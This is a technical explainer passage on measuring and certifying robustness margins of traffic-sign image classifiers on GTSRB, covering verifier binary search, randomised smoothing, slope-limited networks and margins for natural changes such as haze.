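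A proof applies to the numbers that enter the verified network, which are usually those of the cropped and rescaled picture. If rescaling computes each new value as a weighted average with no negative weights, an L∞ change of ε in the camera image remains at most ε afterwards, apart from rounding. A proof that covers changes up to ε in the rescaled picture then also covers changes up to ε in the camera image. Bicubic rescaling uses some negative weights, so it can enlarge the change.

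A disturbance may also make the detector shift its crop by one pixel. On a well-lit sign, this can change pixel values along the edge of a digit by 0.6, about ten times the largest limit in the GTSRB test. Converting the network to 8-bit weights for the vehicle's processor also produces a different function, which needs its own proof unless the verifier worked on the converted network.

A proof for changes of up to 15 grey levels per pixel does not cover even a small black sticker on a white background, because the sticker can change pixel values by more than 200. It also does not cover a slight rotation, which moves dark pixels onto bright ones at every edge. To verify such changes, a tester must define them as a separate region, such as all rotations between −5 and 5 degrees.

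## Closing the gap between the bounds on German traffic signs

A tester who measures a margin by running a verifier at different perturbation sizes needs an efficient order for the runs and a rule for runs that never finish. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) made such measurements on GTSRB in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For a small, rather inaccurate network, they could usually locate the margin to within one or two grey levels. For the convolutional networks, which were much more accurate, they obtained upper bounds but no useful lower bounds.

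### Binary search for one sign

Bosman and colleagues considered 102 L∞ sizes for each sign, from 0 to 101 grey levels. A proof at 10 grey levels also covers every smaller size, and a counterexample at 10 is also a counterexample at every larger size. Binary search can therefore halve the remaining range after each answer, and seven queries are enough if the verifier settles all of them.

Suppose the sign is a 30 and each query may take up to an hour. The search could go as follows.

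| Query | Size in grey levels | Result | Sizes still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Counterexample | 1 to 49 |
| 2 | 25 | Counterexample | 1 to 24 |
| 3 | 12 | Counterexample | 1 to 11 |
| 4 | 6 | Counterexample | 1 to 5 |
| 5 | 3 | Time-out | 1 to 5 |
| 6 | 4 | Time-out | 1 to 5 |
| 7 | 5 | Counterexample | 1 to 4 |
| 8 | 2 | Proof | 3 and 4 |

The time-out at size 3 gives the program neither a proof nor a counterexample (a misclassified picture), so it must not report 3 as a lower or an upper bound. It has to try neighbouring sizes until it has a proof below the unresolved sizes and a counterexample above them.

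The tester may then report that the margin lies between 2/255 and 5/255 (0.008 and 0.020). A report with room for only one number should give the lower bound, 2/255, which Bosman and colleagues use as their conservative value for the critical ε. Nothing justifies reporting the midpoint. The verification gap is three grey levels, or 0.012. Without time-outs it would still have been one grey level, or 0.004, because the tested sizes are that far apart.

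The counterexample may narrow the interval without another query. The seventh query allowed changes of up to 5 grey levels, but the largest change in the picture that the verifier found might be only 4.2, which would lower the upper bound to 4.2.

The queries that would narrow the interval are the most likely to time out, because they test perturbation sizes close to the margin. At very small sizes, linear bounds are often enough for a proof, and at very large sizes a simple attack finds a misclassified image. In between, the verifier may have to split the region into a huge number of branches.

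### Running several queries at once

In k-binary search, the program runs k queries for the same sign in parallel. With k = 2, it could start at 34 and 68 grey levels, which divide the range into thirds. If the query at 34 finds a counterexample first, the program cancels the one at 68 as redundant. If the query at 68 produces a proof first, the program cancels the one at 34. If the query at 34 produces a proof, the one at 68 continues and the program starts another in the range still open.

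Bosman and colleagues tested this on 12 fully connected networks for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 200 sizes per image. Raising k from 1 to 8 shortened the average wait per image from 163 to 74 minutes but increased the processor time from 169 to 454 minutes. At k = 16 the wait rose again to 98 minutes, which they attribute to each query having less memory. The lower bounds were the same for every k.

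They recommend k = 2 because it needed the fewest queries, averaging 11.8 per image against 12.7 for ordinary binary search (k = 1). But memory failures complicate the comparison, since 39% of queries ran out of memory at k = 1 and only 1% at k = 2. Judging by processor times, ordinary binary search is still the better choice for a whole test set. Someone with eight processors and 100 signs should finish sooner by measuring eight signs at a time with k = 1 than by using all eight processors on one sign at a time. Parallel queries are useful when a tester needs the margin of a single sign quickly.

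Bosman and colleagues used ordinary binary search for the traffic signs because their graphics processors could not reliably exchange results or stop a running query.

### Intervals for four traffic-sign networks

They drew 100 test images and 100 training images from GTSRB, spread over the classes, with two or three of each from most classes. They used the α,β-CROWN verifier with a limit of one hour per query.

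Two of the networks are fully connected, so each unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. The smaller has 256 units in each hidden layer and the larger has 1,024. The other two are convolutional, so each unit processes a small patch of the picture. Convolutional network A has the design that Wu and colleagues used for DeepGame. B has one of Postovan and Erașcu's designs, but with ordinary weights instead of binarised ones.

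Bosman and colleagues trained the networks both in the standard way and adversarially, on images that an attack had altered by up to 8 grey levels. The FGSM (fast gradient sign method) attack makes the whole change in one step, while the PGD (projected gradient descent) attack takes many small steps. Accuracy in the table is for the full test set, but the other columns cover only the sampled test images that the network labels correctly.

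| Network | Training | Accuracy | Images with an unresolved query inside the interval | Mean gap | Mean gap in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected | Standard | 80.0% | 25% | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| | FGSM | 60.4% | 66% | 0.019 | 4.8 |
| | PGD | 61.3% | 67% | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| Large fully connected | Standard | 79.4% | 63% | 0.010 | 2.6 |
| | FGSM | 58.6% | 76% | 0.028 | 7.1 |
| | PGD | 67.3% | 85% | 0.029 | 7.4 |
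| Convolutional A | Standard | 92.7% | 85% | 0.016 | 4.1 |
| | FGSM | 85.7% | 90% | 0.029 | 7.4 |
| | PGD | 79.3% | 100% | 0.048 | 12.2 |
| Convolutional B | Standard | 94.7% | 86% | 0.013 | 3.3 |
| | FGSM | 88.0% | 96% | 0.031 | 7.9 |

An image without unresolved queries has a gap of one grey level, and an image with one has a gap of at least two. If a quarter of the images have unresolved queries, the mean gap is at least 1.25 grey levels. The small network with standard training has a mean gap of 1.3, so its intervals are almost as narrow as they can be. For its PGD-trained version, 67% of images are unresolved, so the mean gap must be at least 1.67 grey levels, or 0.0065, and the published value of 0.005 cannot be right.

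Adding the mean gap to the mean lower bound gives the mean upper bound. For the small network, the average margin is between about 2.0 and 3.3 grey levels after standard training and between 5.9 and 10.7 after FGSM training. These ranges don't overlap, so adversarial training increased the average margin of correct decisions. It also lowered the accuracy by almost 20 points. If every wrong decision in the sample counts as a margin of zero, FGSM training still increased the average, from at most 2.8 grey levels to at least 4.2.

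The bounds are less conclusive for the large network, whose average margin lies between 1.8 and 4.3 grey levels after standard training and between 3.6 and 10.7 after FGSM training. Bosman and colleagues conclude from their plots that adversarial training helped here too. This is likely, but the bounds alone don't rule out a slight decline. The bounds also don't determine which of the two fully connected networks has the larger average margin after standard training.

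### Why a lower bound of zero is not a margin of zero

For the convolutional networks, the lower bounds were generally 0. The search includes a size of 0, at which no pixel changes, so a correctly labelled picture trivially passes. When no query at a larger size produces a proof, the lower bound stays at 0. This result reflects the verifier's failure to find a proof and does not indicate how close the decision boundary is.

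In the runs on convolutional networks, Bosman and colleagues recorded 6,852 errors and no time-outs, and the average query lasted less than half a minute. The errors probably came from a lack of memory. The two networks have about 221,000 and 260,000 units, compared with 1,000 and 6,000 in the fully connected ones, and each graphics processor had only 11 gigabytes of memory. More time per query would probably not have helped, but newer hardware or a verifier that needs less memory might.

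The true margins are almost certainly positive. A ReLU network's scores can change only at a limited rate as the image changes, so a positive score gap guarantees a positive margin. If the complete verifier crashes, a tester can still compute interval bounds or plain linear bounds, which need much less memory, and report a small positive lower bound instead of 0.

When the lower bound is 0, the gap equals the upper bound. The average upper bound for convolutional network A is therefore about 4.1 grey levels after standard training and 12.2 after PGD training. With standard training, about 15% of its images had no unresolved query. If their lower bounds were also 0, the verifier must have found a counterexample at one grey level, so these decisions are fragile. After PGD training, every image had at least one unresolved query.

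Attacks on the full test set support the same conclusion. Under a PGD attack of up to 4 grey levels, network A's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 26.6% with standard training, but only from 79.3% to 63.7% with PGD training. At 8 grey levels, the PGD-trained version labelled 45.8% of the signs correctly. A stronger attack might lower these figures, but they would be very surprising if the margins were close to zero.

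### Spending the computing time better

The GTSRB measurements took 3,795 hours on graphics processors. About 96% of that time went to the 3,648 queries that reached the one-hour limit and returned nothing. The average image took 26 minutes on the small network with standard training and seven hours on the large PGD-trained one.

One remedy is to compute the upper bounds with attacks. Berger, Eberhardt and colleagues do this in *Empirical Analysis of Upper Bounds for Robustness Distributions using Adversarial Attacks*, and their code is in ADA-research's *Robustness-Estimation-Experiments*. According to Wünsch (2026) in *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks*, they keep the binary search but run an attack such as PGD instead of a verifier at each perturbation size. He describes the resulting upper bounds as near-optimal and the method as 100 to 10,000 times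 faster than complete verification. At that speed, a measurement that takes a verifier an hour would take between 0.4 and 36 seconds.

These experiments used handwritten digits, and verifiers cannot yet check such upper bounds on the convolutional traffic-sign networks. Binary search with an attack can also miss smaller changes that would cause a misclassification. If the attack happens to fail at 12 grey levels, the search moves on to larger sizes and may never try 6, where it would have succeeded.

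The two approaches work well together because an attack finds an upper bound in seconds, and the verifier then tests only smaller sizes. For the 30 sign, this would have avoided the first four queries but not the two time-outs, which took far longer. For queries that time out, the tester has to choose between a longer time limit and a wider interval. If the required margin is 3 grey levels, it makes sense to spend the extra hours on the query at 3 and leave the one at 4 unresolved.

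Training for provable robustness can also narrow the gap. One small convolutional network for digits had a mean gap of 0.012 after standard training and 0.006 after training with one such method, DiffAI. Verifying the DiffAI version took less than a third as long per image, but its accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.3% for the standard version. Bosman and colleagues did not try this kind of training on traffic signs.

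Other proposals change the verifier. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the range of each unit from samples, which makes the certified sizes up to 3.31 times larger than those of related methods. The guarantee then holds only with a certain probability, so the result is not a proven lower bound. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* keeps the full guarantee and saves work by verifying the regions around several images together. Choosing which images to group is difficult because a combined region can have more unstable units and may produce counterexamples that belong to none of the original regions.

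### The distribution of margins across images

The margins of many images give a network's robust accuracy at every perturbation size. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (2024), Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured the margins of about 1,000 test digits on each of three networks. Two of the networks had almost the same robust accuracy at a size of 0.012, 94.8% and 93.9%. At 0.04, the first had fallen to 40.4% and the second to 71.9%.

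On 11 of the 12 digit networks in the larger study, the lower bounds were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most values in such a distribution are small, and a few are much larger. If this held generally, a tester could measure a modest sample and estimate how many unseen images have a margin below a given small size.

The evidence for the log-normal shape is weaker than it sounds. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the observed cumulative distribution and the fitted one. With at most 100 images per network, it can miss moderate differences. When they repeated the test with 400 images on a few of the networks, it rejected the log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of discrete values. It is just as possible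 that the log-normal curve is only an approximation, which would be least reliable for the rare, very fragile images that matter most for safety.

On GTSRB, both fully connected networks failed the test after standard training. After adversarial training, the small one passed on both training and test images, while the large one passed on only one of the two sets, and which set depended on the attack. But the test used the lower bounds, and for the adversarially trained networks at least 66% of the test images had unresolved queries. The distribution of these bounds may therefore reflect which queries the verifier left unresolved as much as where the decision boundaries lie. The lower bounds for test images also include zeros in every case, which a log-normal distribution does not allow.

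Margins might be larger on training images than on new ones, since training can move the decision boundary away from the images it uses. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference for the digit networks or the fully connected traffic-sign networks. The small traffic-sign network labels 98.9% of the training images correctly but only 80.0% of the test images, yet its mean lower bound on correctly labelled images is 0.009 for training images and 0.008 for test images. The distribution excludes mislabelled images, so it doesn't reflect the drop in accuracy. Test images are still the safer choice because a small difference in margins could exist, and Bosman, Münz and colleagues did find a significant difference for one of their three digit networks when they used about 1,000 images of each kind instead of 100.

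*Robustness Margin* (Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) proposes summarizing the margins with a low quantile, such as the size that 95% of correct decisions withstand. Its "robustness margin" therefore describes a whole network rather than a single decision. To estimate this quantile from 100 images, a tester can sort their margins from smallest to largest. The second and eleventh values enclose the true 5% quantile with about 95% confidence. When the margins are known only as intervals, the tester can use the second-smallest lower bound and the eleventh-smallest upper bound.

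In the experiments on digits, this method needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks was more robust. A version that assumes a log-normal distribution needed about 100. Given the mixed results on GTSRB, 200 is the safer minimum for testing traffic-sign networks. But more images reduce only the sampling error. For the convolutional networks, the second-smallest lower bound would still be 0 with 10,000 images.

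### Differences between networks and classes

An image's margin on one network poorly predicts its margin on another. Bosman and colleagues ranked the digit images by their lower bounds on each of the 12 networks and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.55 over all pairs of networks on training images and 0.39 on test images. On test images, individual pairs ranged from 0.13 to 0.72, and networks with similar designs tended to agree more. They did not report these correlations for traffic signs. If the pattern is similar for signs, a manufacturer that replaces a vehicle's classifier has to measure the margins again, including those of signs that were safe before.

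Margins also differ between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured margins for 100 training and 100 test images of each digit and found significant differences between most pairs of digits on each of their three networks. The pattern varied by network, so a network could have larger margins than another on one digit and smaller margins on a different digit. They also measured targeted margins for images of the digit 9, which depended strongly on the target digit and the network.

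The 100 test images in the GTSRB study are too few to compare 43 classes. In 2024, Bosman, Münz and colleagues wrote that they were running the class experiments on GTSRB, but they do not appear to have published the results yet. Computing time may be part of the reason. At the rates of the earlier study, measuring 100 images per class, or 4,300 decisions, would take about 1,900 hours on a graphics processor for the small network with standard training and about 30,000 hours for the large PGD-trained one, not including any targeted margins.

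## Certifying a margin by adding noise

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size or design, including the convolutional traffic-sign networks that are too large for a verifier, because it doesn't analyse their units. It runs the network on many noisy copies of a sign and counts the answers. The counts give a lower bound on the L2 margin of a new classifier that decides by a vote among the noisy copies, not on the margin of the original network.

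### The vote and the radius

Call the original network the base classifier, f. To make a noisy copy of a picture x, a program adds an independent random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier, g, gives x the class that f returns most often for such copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 length below

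R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

alters the answer of g. The symbols mean the following:

- σ is the noise level, on the same scale as the pixel values. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0.25 is about 64 grey levels.
- pA is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning class, or a proven lower limit on that probability.
- pB is the probability of the runner-up class, or a proven upper limit on it.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed value has a 99% chance of lying less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. Likewise, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33.

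Suppose σ is 0.25 and the winning class has a proven share of at least 99%. The most cautious assumption is that the runner-up gets the remaining 1%, which gives R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 0.58.

The formula comes from working out the most that a change δ to the picture could hurt the vote. The change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f gave the winning class to 99% of the original cloud, so we have to assume that the other 1% lies where it does the most damage. The shift multiplies the probability density at each point by a factor that grows in the direction of δ, so wrong answers do the most damage as far as possible in that direction. The worst possible f therefore has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with 99% of the original cloud on the near side. That boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.58.

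If the picture moves 0.3 towards this boundary, the winning class still gets 87% of the votes. At 0.58 it gets half. For any other f with the same starting share, the winning class loses no more votes than this over the same distance, so g's answer stays the same at every distance below 0.58. If the runner-up's starting share has its own upper limit, the same argument limits how fast that share can grow, and R is the distance at which the two shares could meet.

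A linear classifier with two classes is the worst case that the formula assumes, so R equals the true margin. In the two-pixel example with a margin of 0.24, noise with σ = 0.25 leaves 83% of copies on the correct side, and the formula gives 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.83) ≈ 0.24. For other classifiers, the true margin of g may be larger than R, but Cohen and colleagues show that the two shares alone aren't enough to certify a larger radius.

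### Counting the votes

For a deep network, nobody can compute pA exactly, so a program estimates it from samples. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the program first classifies 100 noisy copies of the image and picks the most common class. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for that class, and computes a lower limit on the class's true share that holds with 99.9% confidence. About 99,100 votes would be enough to prove the 99% share. If the lower limit is not above one half, the program abstains and returns no radius.

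Even if all n copies agree, the share may be below 100%. Its lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000, that is 99.993%, which corresponds to 3.81 standard deviations, so R is at most 0.25 × 3.81 ≈ 0.95. Increasing n raises this maximum very slowly.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest R with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |
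| 1,000,000 | 1.09 |

A tester who needs a larger radius must therefore use more noise, which makes signs harder to read. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of pictures correctly, and 49% were correct with a radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1.00, it labelled only 44% correctly, and 12% had a radius of at least 3. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each picture. The guarantee still holds if σ is constant within the certified region.

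At 99.9% confidence, the procedure returns too large a radius with probability at most 0.1%. Over the 12,630 GTSRB test pictures, that allows up to about 13 false certificates on average. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even this rate unacceptable in security-critical settings and object that lowering it takes many more copies. For clear decisions, though, a lower error rate reduces the radius only slightly. If all 100,000 copies agree, going from one error in a thousand to one in a million lowers the cap from 0.95 to 0.91. CLEVER also relies on random samples, but it has no such bound on its error rate.

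### Which classifier the certificate describes

A certificate for g gives no guarantee for a car that runs f. Suppose f misreads a 30 sign as an 80 after a change of L2 length 0.05. If the images it misreads this way fill only a tiny part of image space, hardly any noisy copies will be among them, and the vote for 30 may still reach 99%. The margin of g is at least 0.58 in that case, but the margin of f is at most 0.05. The two classifiers may also disagree about the unaltered image.

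The noise is also much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a 32-by-32 colour picture is about 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9 from the original in L2 distance, 24 times the certified radius of 0.58. The votes therefore provide almost no information about how f behaves close to the sign.

The car benefits from the certificate only if it runs the vote itself. Choosing a label takes far fewer copies than certifying a radius. The program of Cohen and colleagues compares the two leading classes and abstains unless the winner is clearly ahead. To keep the error rate at or below 0.1% with 100 copies, the winner needs at least 67 votes if only two classes receive any. Under the same limit on ImageNet, the program abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

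An attacker can exploit this rule with a change slightly smaller than R, which may bring the vote close to a tie and leave the car without a label. The certificate rules out a wrong winner in the full vote, but it does not ensure that a vote among 100 copies is decisive.

The base classifier usually needs new training as well. A network trained only on clean signs may fail on noisy ones, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply when the training images contain no noise. Alternatively, a denoising program can process the image before the network classifies it. Adding noise may also push pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. The guarantee still holds if these values are clipped as part of f, because the theorem assumes nothing about f.

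### The cost of a vote

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture on a single graphics card, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. At the CIFAR-10 speed, certifying the whole GTSRB test set would take about 53 hours. The time depends on how long the network takes to label a picture, not on how many of its units are unstable, so every decision takes about the same time. The verifier, by contrast, averaged seven hours per sign on the large PGD-trained network.

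In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude that smoothing is too slow for vehicles, because it needs hundreds or thousands of runs and a vehicle's perception has only tens of milliseconds. That conclusion is too strict for a small classifier, which can process 100 noisy copies in 15 milliseconds at the rate of about 100,000 in 15 seconds. However, a vote among 1,000 copies would take 150 milliseconds, and a vehicle's processor may be slower than a desktop graphics card.

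Several recent methods are designed to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrates its predictions on a set of pictures so that the resulting radii are valid with a stated probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes that need less computation, with "marginal" guarantees. A marginal guarantee limits the share of errors over many pictures from the same source as the calibration set. It is weaker evidence about a single sign, especially one photographed in weather that the calibration set lacks.

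### Networks with a built-in slope limit

Dividing the score gap by the steepest slope gives a poor lower bound for a normally trained network. A designer can improve the bound by building the network so that its slope cannot exceed 1, which means that the list of scores never changes by more than the picture does, measured in L2 length. The margin is then at least the score gap divided by √2. If the gap is 0.5, the margin is at least 0.35. The car gets the gap from the scores it computes each time it classifies a sign.

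The slope of a whole network is at most the product of the slopes of its layers, so limiting each layer's slope to 1 also limits the network's slope to 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. The first adds a penalty during training, but this only brings the layers close to the limit. The second computes the weights with a formula whose result always respects the limit. The third starts with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, and keeps them orthogonal at every training step.

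Training must then widen the score gaps, and the slope limit means it can't do this by scaling up all the scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network had a score gap of 10.2, yet its label changed at an L2 distance of about 0.07. The network with a slope limit had a proven margin of about 0.24.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) points out that this is the best possible bound given only the gap and the slope limit. A tester can find an upper bound with an ordinary gradient search, and both bounds then apply to the network in the car.

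Smoothing works by the same principle. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of a class's share of the vote can change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. With σ = 0.25, that limit is 4 for each class, so the gap between two classes can change by at most 8 per unit. If the top class has 99% of the vote and the runner-up has the other 1%, the gap is 4.65, and the certified margin is again 4.65/8 ≈ 0.58.

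The strongest published results for networks with slope limits come from LipNeXt, which keeps its matrices orthogonal during training. Trained with additional computer-generated pictures, it labels 92.7% of CIFAR-10 correctly. It labels 81.7% correctly with a proven margin of at least 36/255 in L2 distance, and 55.8% with a proven margin of at least 108/255. These distances measure the total change across a picture, not the change per pixel. Spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour picture, 36/255 changes each value by only 0.65 grey levels, and 108/255 by 1.9.

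Smoothing is still ahead at larger distances. LipNeXt's best ImageNet network for an L2 distance of 1 has two billion parameters and provably classifies 22.4% of pictures correctly at that distance. Smoothing reached 37% in 2019, although Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 pictures and their guarantee is statistical.

The certified margin is valid only if the slope limit is correct. A common method of computing a layer's slope approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates the slope and makes the certified margin too large. Brau, Piras and colleagues report that a formal check of one certification program exposed serious flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, but attacks within that distance caused more misclassifications than the certificates allowed.

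### Certified accuracy on German signs

*CARE* (2022) reports smoothing results for 12 of the 43 GTSRB classes, at 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the percentage of pictures correctly labelled with a certified L2 radius of at least the stated size. "Noise training" is the basic method, and "consistency training" also penalises a network when its predictions differ between noisy copies of the same picture. The CARE system adds networks that recognise features such as an octagonal border, and combines the networks' outputs using rules such as "an octagonal sign is a stop sign".

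| Method | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 97.9 | 92.6 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Consistency training | 99.4 | 95.3 | 78.0 | 71.0 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| CARE | 99.6 | 96.7 | 79.4 | 72.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |

Each figure is the best result from three noise levels (0.12, 0.25 and 0.50), so a single classifier may not achieve a whole row. The results at 1.2 must come from σ = 0.50, since reaching that radius with σ = 0.25 would take more than eight million noisy copies, all classified the same way. The choice of classes also makes the task easier, because it includes the speed limits 20, 50 and 120 but leaves out 30 and 80, the pair confused in earlier searches.

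Two of the study's results conflict. With noise training, 74.3% of pictures have a certified radius of at least 0.6, but at most 72.0% were still classified correctly under attacks of that size at any of the three noise levels. Attacks should almost never succeed within a certified radius. The attack test may have counted abstentions as errors or used different pictures.

There appear to be no published GTSRB results for networks with built-in slope limits. The CIFAR-10 figures are only a rough guide, because traffic signs look more alike than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, but the GTSRB images show few different physical signs.

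### Choosing between the methods

A certificate needs an L2 radius of at least 0.65 to guarantee the earlier L∞ requirement of 3 grey levels at 32 by 32 pixels. If the CARE radii use the 0-to-1 scale, between 72% and 75% of the pictures in its 12 classes meet this requirement. At σ = 0.25, the largest radius that can be certified with up to 100,000 votes is 0.95, which corresponds to 4.4 grey levels and is therefore too small to guarantee 5.

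A verifier can work with the L∞ limit directly, which avoids the loss from converting an L2 radius. A verifier should be the first choice if the car's network is already fixed and is small enough to verify. It can also return a counterexample, whereas a small certified radius may only mean that the bound is loose.

If the designer can still choose the network, a built-in slope limit is attractive for small L2 changes, because it gives a lower bound on the margin of every decision on the road with almost no extra computation. The designer should first check that the network still reads ordinary signs accurately enough. Smoothing suits larger L2 changes and networks that are too big for a verifier, provided that the vehicle can classify many noisy copies of each image and take a vote. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extends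 smoothing to rotations and shifts.

If the network cannot be changed, is too large for an exact verifier, and runs too slowly to take a vote over many noisy copies of the image, the tester can use only gradient searches and interval or linear bounds.

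## Measuring margins for changes that happen on the road

The margins measured so far allow each pixel value to change independently. The nearest misclassified image is then usually the original plus a faint pattern that a camera is very unlikely to record by accident. Fog, dusk and a tilted signpost change the image much more than this pattern does, but in different directions in pixel space.

### Random noise against the worst case

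Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, compared random and worst-case changes for linear classifiers with two classes. Suppose such a classifier reads a 32-by-32 colour sign with an L2 margin of 0.24. The worst-case change moves the image straight to the decision boundary, a distance of 0.24. A random change of length t typically moves the image only t/√3072, or about t/55, along that line, and half the time it moves the image away from the boundary. For the typical movement to equal 0.24, the random change must be 0.24 × 55.4 ≈ 13.3 long, and even then it alters the label only about 16% of the time.

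For a 1% chance of changing the label, the random change must be about 5.7 long, or 24 times the margin. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for this chance the factor always lies between 0.31√n and 1.07√n, where n is the number of pixel values, which here means between 17 and 59. They also trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. It changed its answer at an average distance of 0.08 in the worst case and 0.97 for random noise, a factor of 12, which matches the flat-boundary calculation for pictures with 784 pixels. Two classifiers with curved boundaries had factors of 11 and 10.

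Camera noise is therefore unlikely to change a linear classifier's decision. If each value of the sign varies with a standard deviation of five grey levels, the boundary is 12 standard deviations away, and noise will practically never push the image across it.

Weather changes many pixels together, so the effects on the score can add up. For the earlier linear classifier with a weight of 0.01 on every pixel value, slightly dimmer light is the worst case. If half the weights were −0.01 instead, the same darkening would leave the score gap unchanged. A tester can't tell these cases apart from the pixel margin alone, and so has to measure each kind of change separately.

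### Equal margins, different chances of failure

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the margin is not enough to measure robustness even to accidental noise, because two decisions with the same margin may have different chances of failing.

Two signs with the same margin can be misclassified at different rates under noise if the boundaries near them have different shapes. Suppose only two pixels matter, noise changes each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both signs have an L2 margin of 0.2. If the boundary near the first sign is flat, noise pushes the image across it 2.3% of the time. If the boundary forms a circle around the second sign, noise pushes the image across it 13.5% of the time, because a large enough change in any direction causes a misclassification.

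The noise may also be stronger in some directions than in others. If its standard deviation is 0.1 in the first pixel and 0.05 in the second, a flat boundary 0.2 away in the first pixel's direction again gives a failure rate of 2.3%, while one 0.2 away in the second pixel's direction gives 0.003%.

Scher and Trügler describe the likely disturbances of each input by a probability distribution and report the probability that the label stays the same. They estimate it by drawing disturbed copies of the input and counting how many keep the label. On two small datasets, one of flower measurements and one of radar signals, ranking decisions by this probability gave a partly different order from ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. They did not test images, and they consider plain sampling unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions.

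That limit is less severe than it sounds. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) applies the same idea to images with Gaussian noise and points out that the sampling error depends on the number of copies, not the number of pixels. Average-case robustness is the share of noisy copies that keep the original label, which a smoothed classifier also estimates from its votes. Rare failures are harder to measure, because even if all 10,000 copies keep the original label, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

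Han and colleagues also avoid most of the sampling by treating the network as linear near the picture. With two classes, the share is then the probability that a standard normal variable is below d/σ, where d is the linear estimate of the margin and σ is the noise level. With more classes, the calculation must avoid double-counting copies that cross two boundaries. For 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, sampling 10,000 copies of each took 20 minutes on a graphics processor, and the linear estimate took two seconds. A more accurate version, which averages over five noisy copies, took six seconds. Both estimates become less accurate as the noise grows.

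The pictures with the lowest shares tended to show an object similar in colour to its background. Signs in deep shade would probably score badly for the same reason, but the study includes no traffic signs. The result also depends on the assumed noise, so a share of 99.9% under Gaussian noise gives no information about how the classifier performs in fog.

### Margins in physical units

To measure a margin for fog or rotation, the tester replaces the norm with a single parameter that controls how much of the effect is applied to the whole image. The margin is the smallest value of that parameter at which the label changes.

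| Change | New value of a pixel | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Interpolated from the place in the original that the rotation moves there | Degrees |
| Brightness | x + b, cut off at 0 and 1 | Grey levels |
| Blur | Weighted average of the surrounding pixels, with weights that follow a bell curve | Standard deviation of the curve, in pixels |
| Haze | (1 − h) × x + h × C, where C is the colour of the haze | Density h, from 0 to 1 |
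| Covered area | The colour of the cover, inside the patch | Side length, or share of the sign |

In *DeepCert*, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured haze margins on the seven GTSRB classes for speed limits from 30 to 120. For two small networks, they used a verifier to compute the L∞ margin and the haze margin of the first 30 correctly classified pictures of one speed limit. The table shows four of these signs.

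| Sign | L∞ margin, network A | L∞ margin, network B | Haze margin, network A | Haze margin, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

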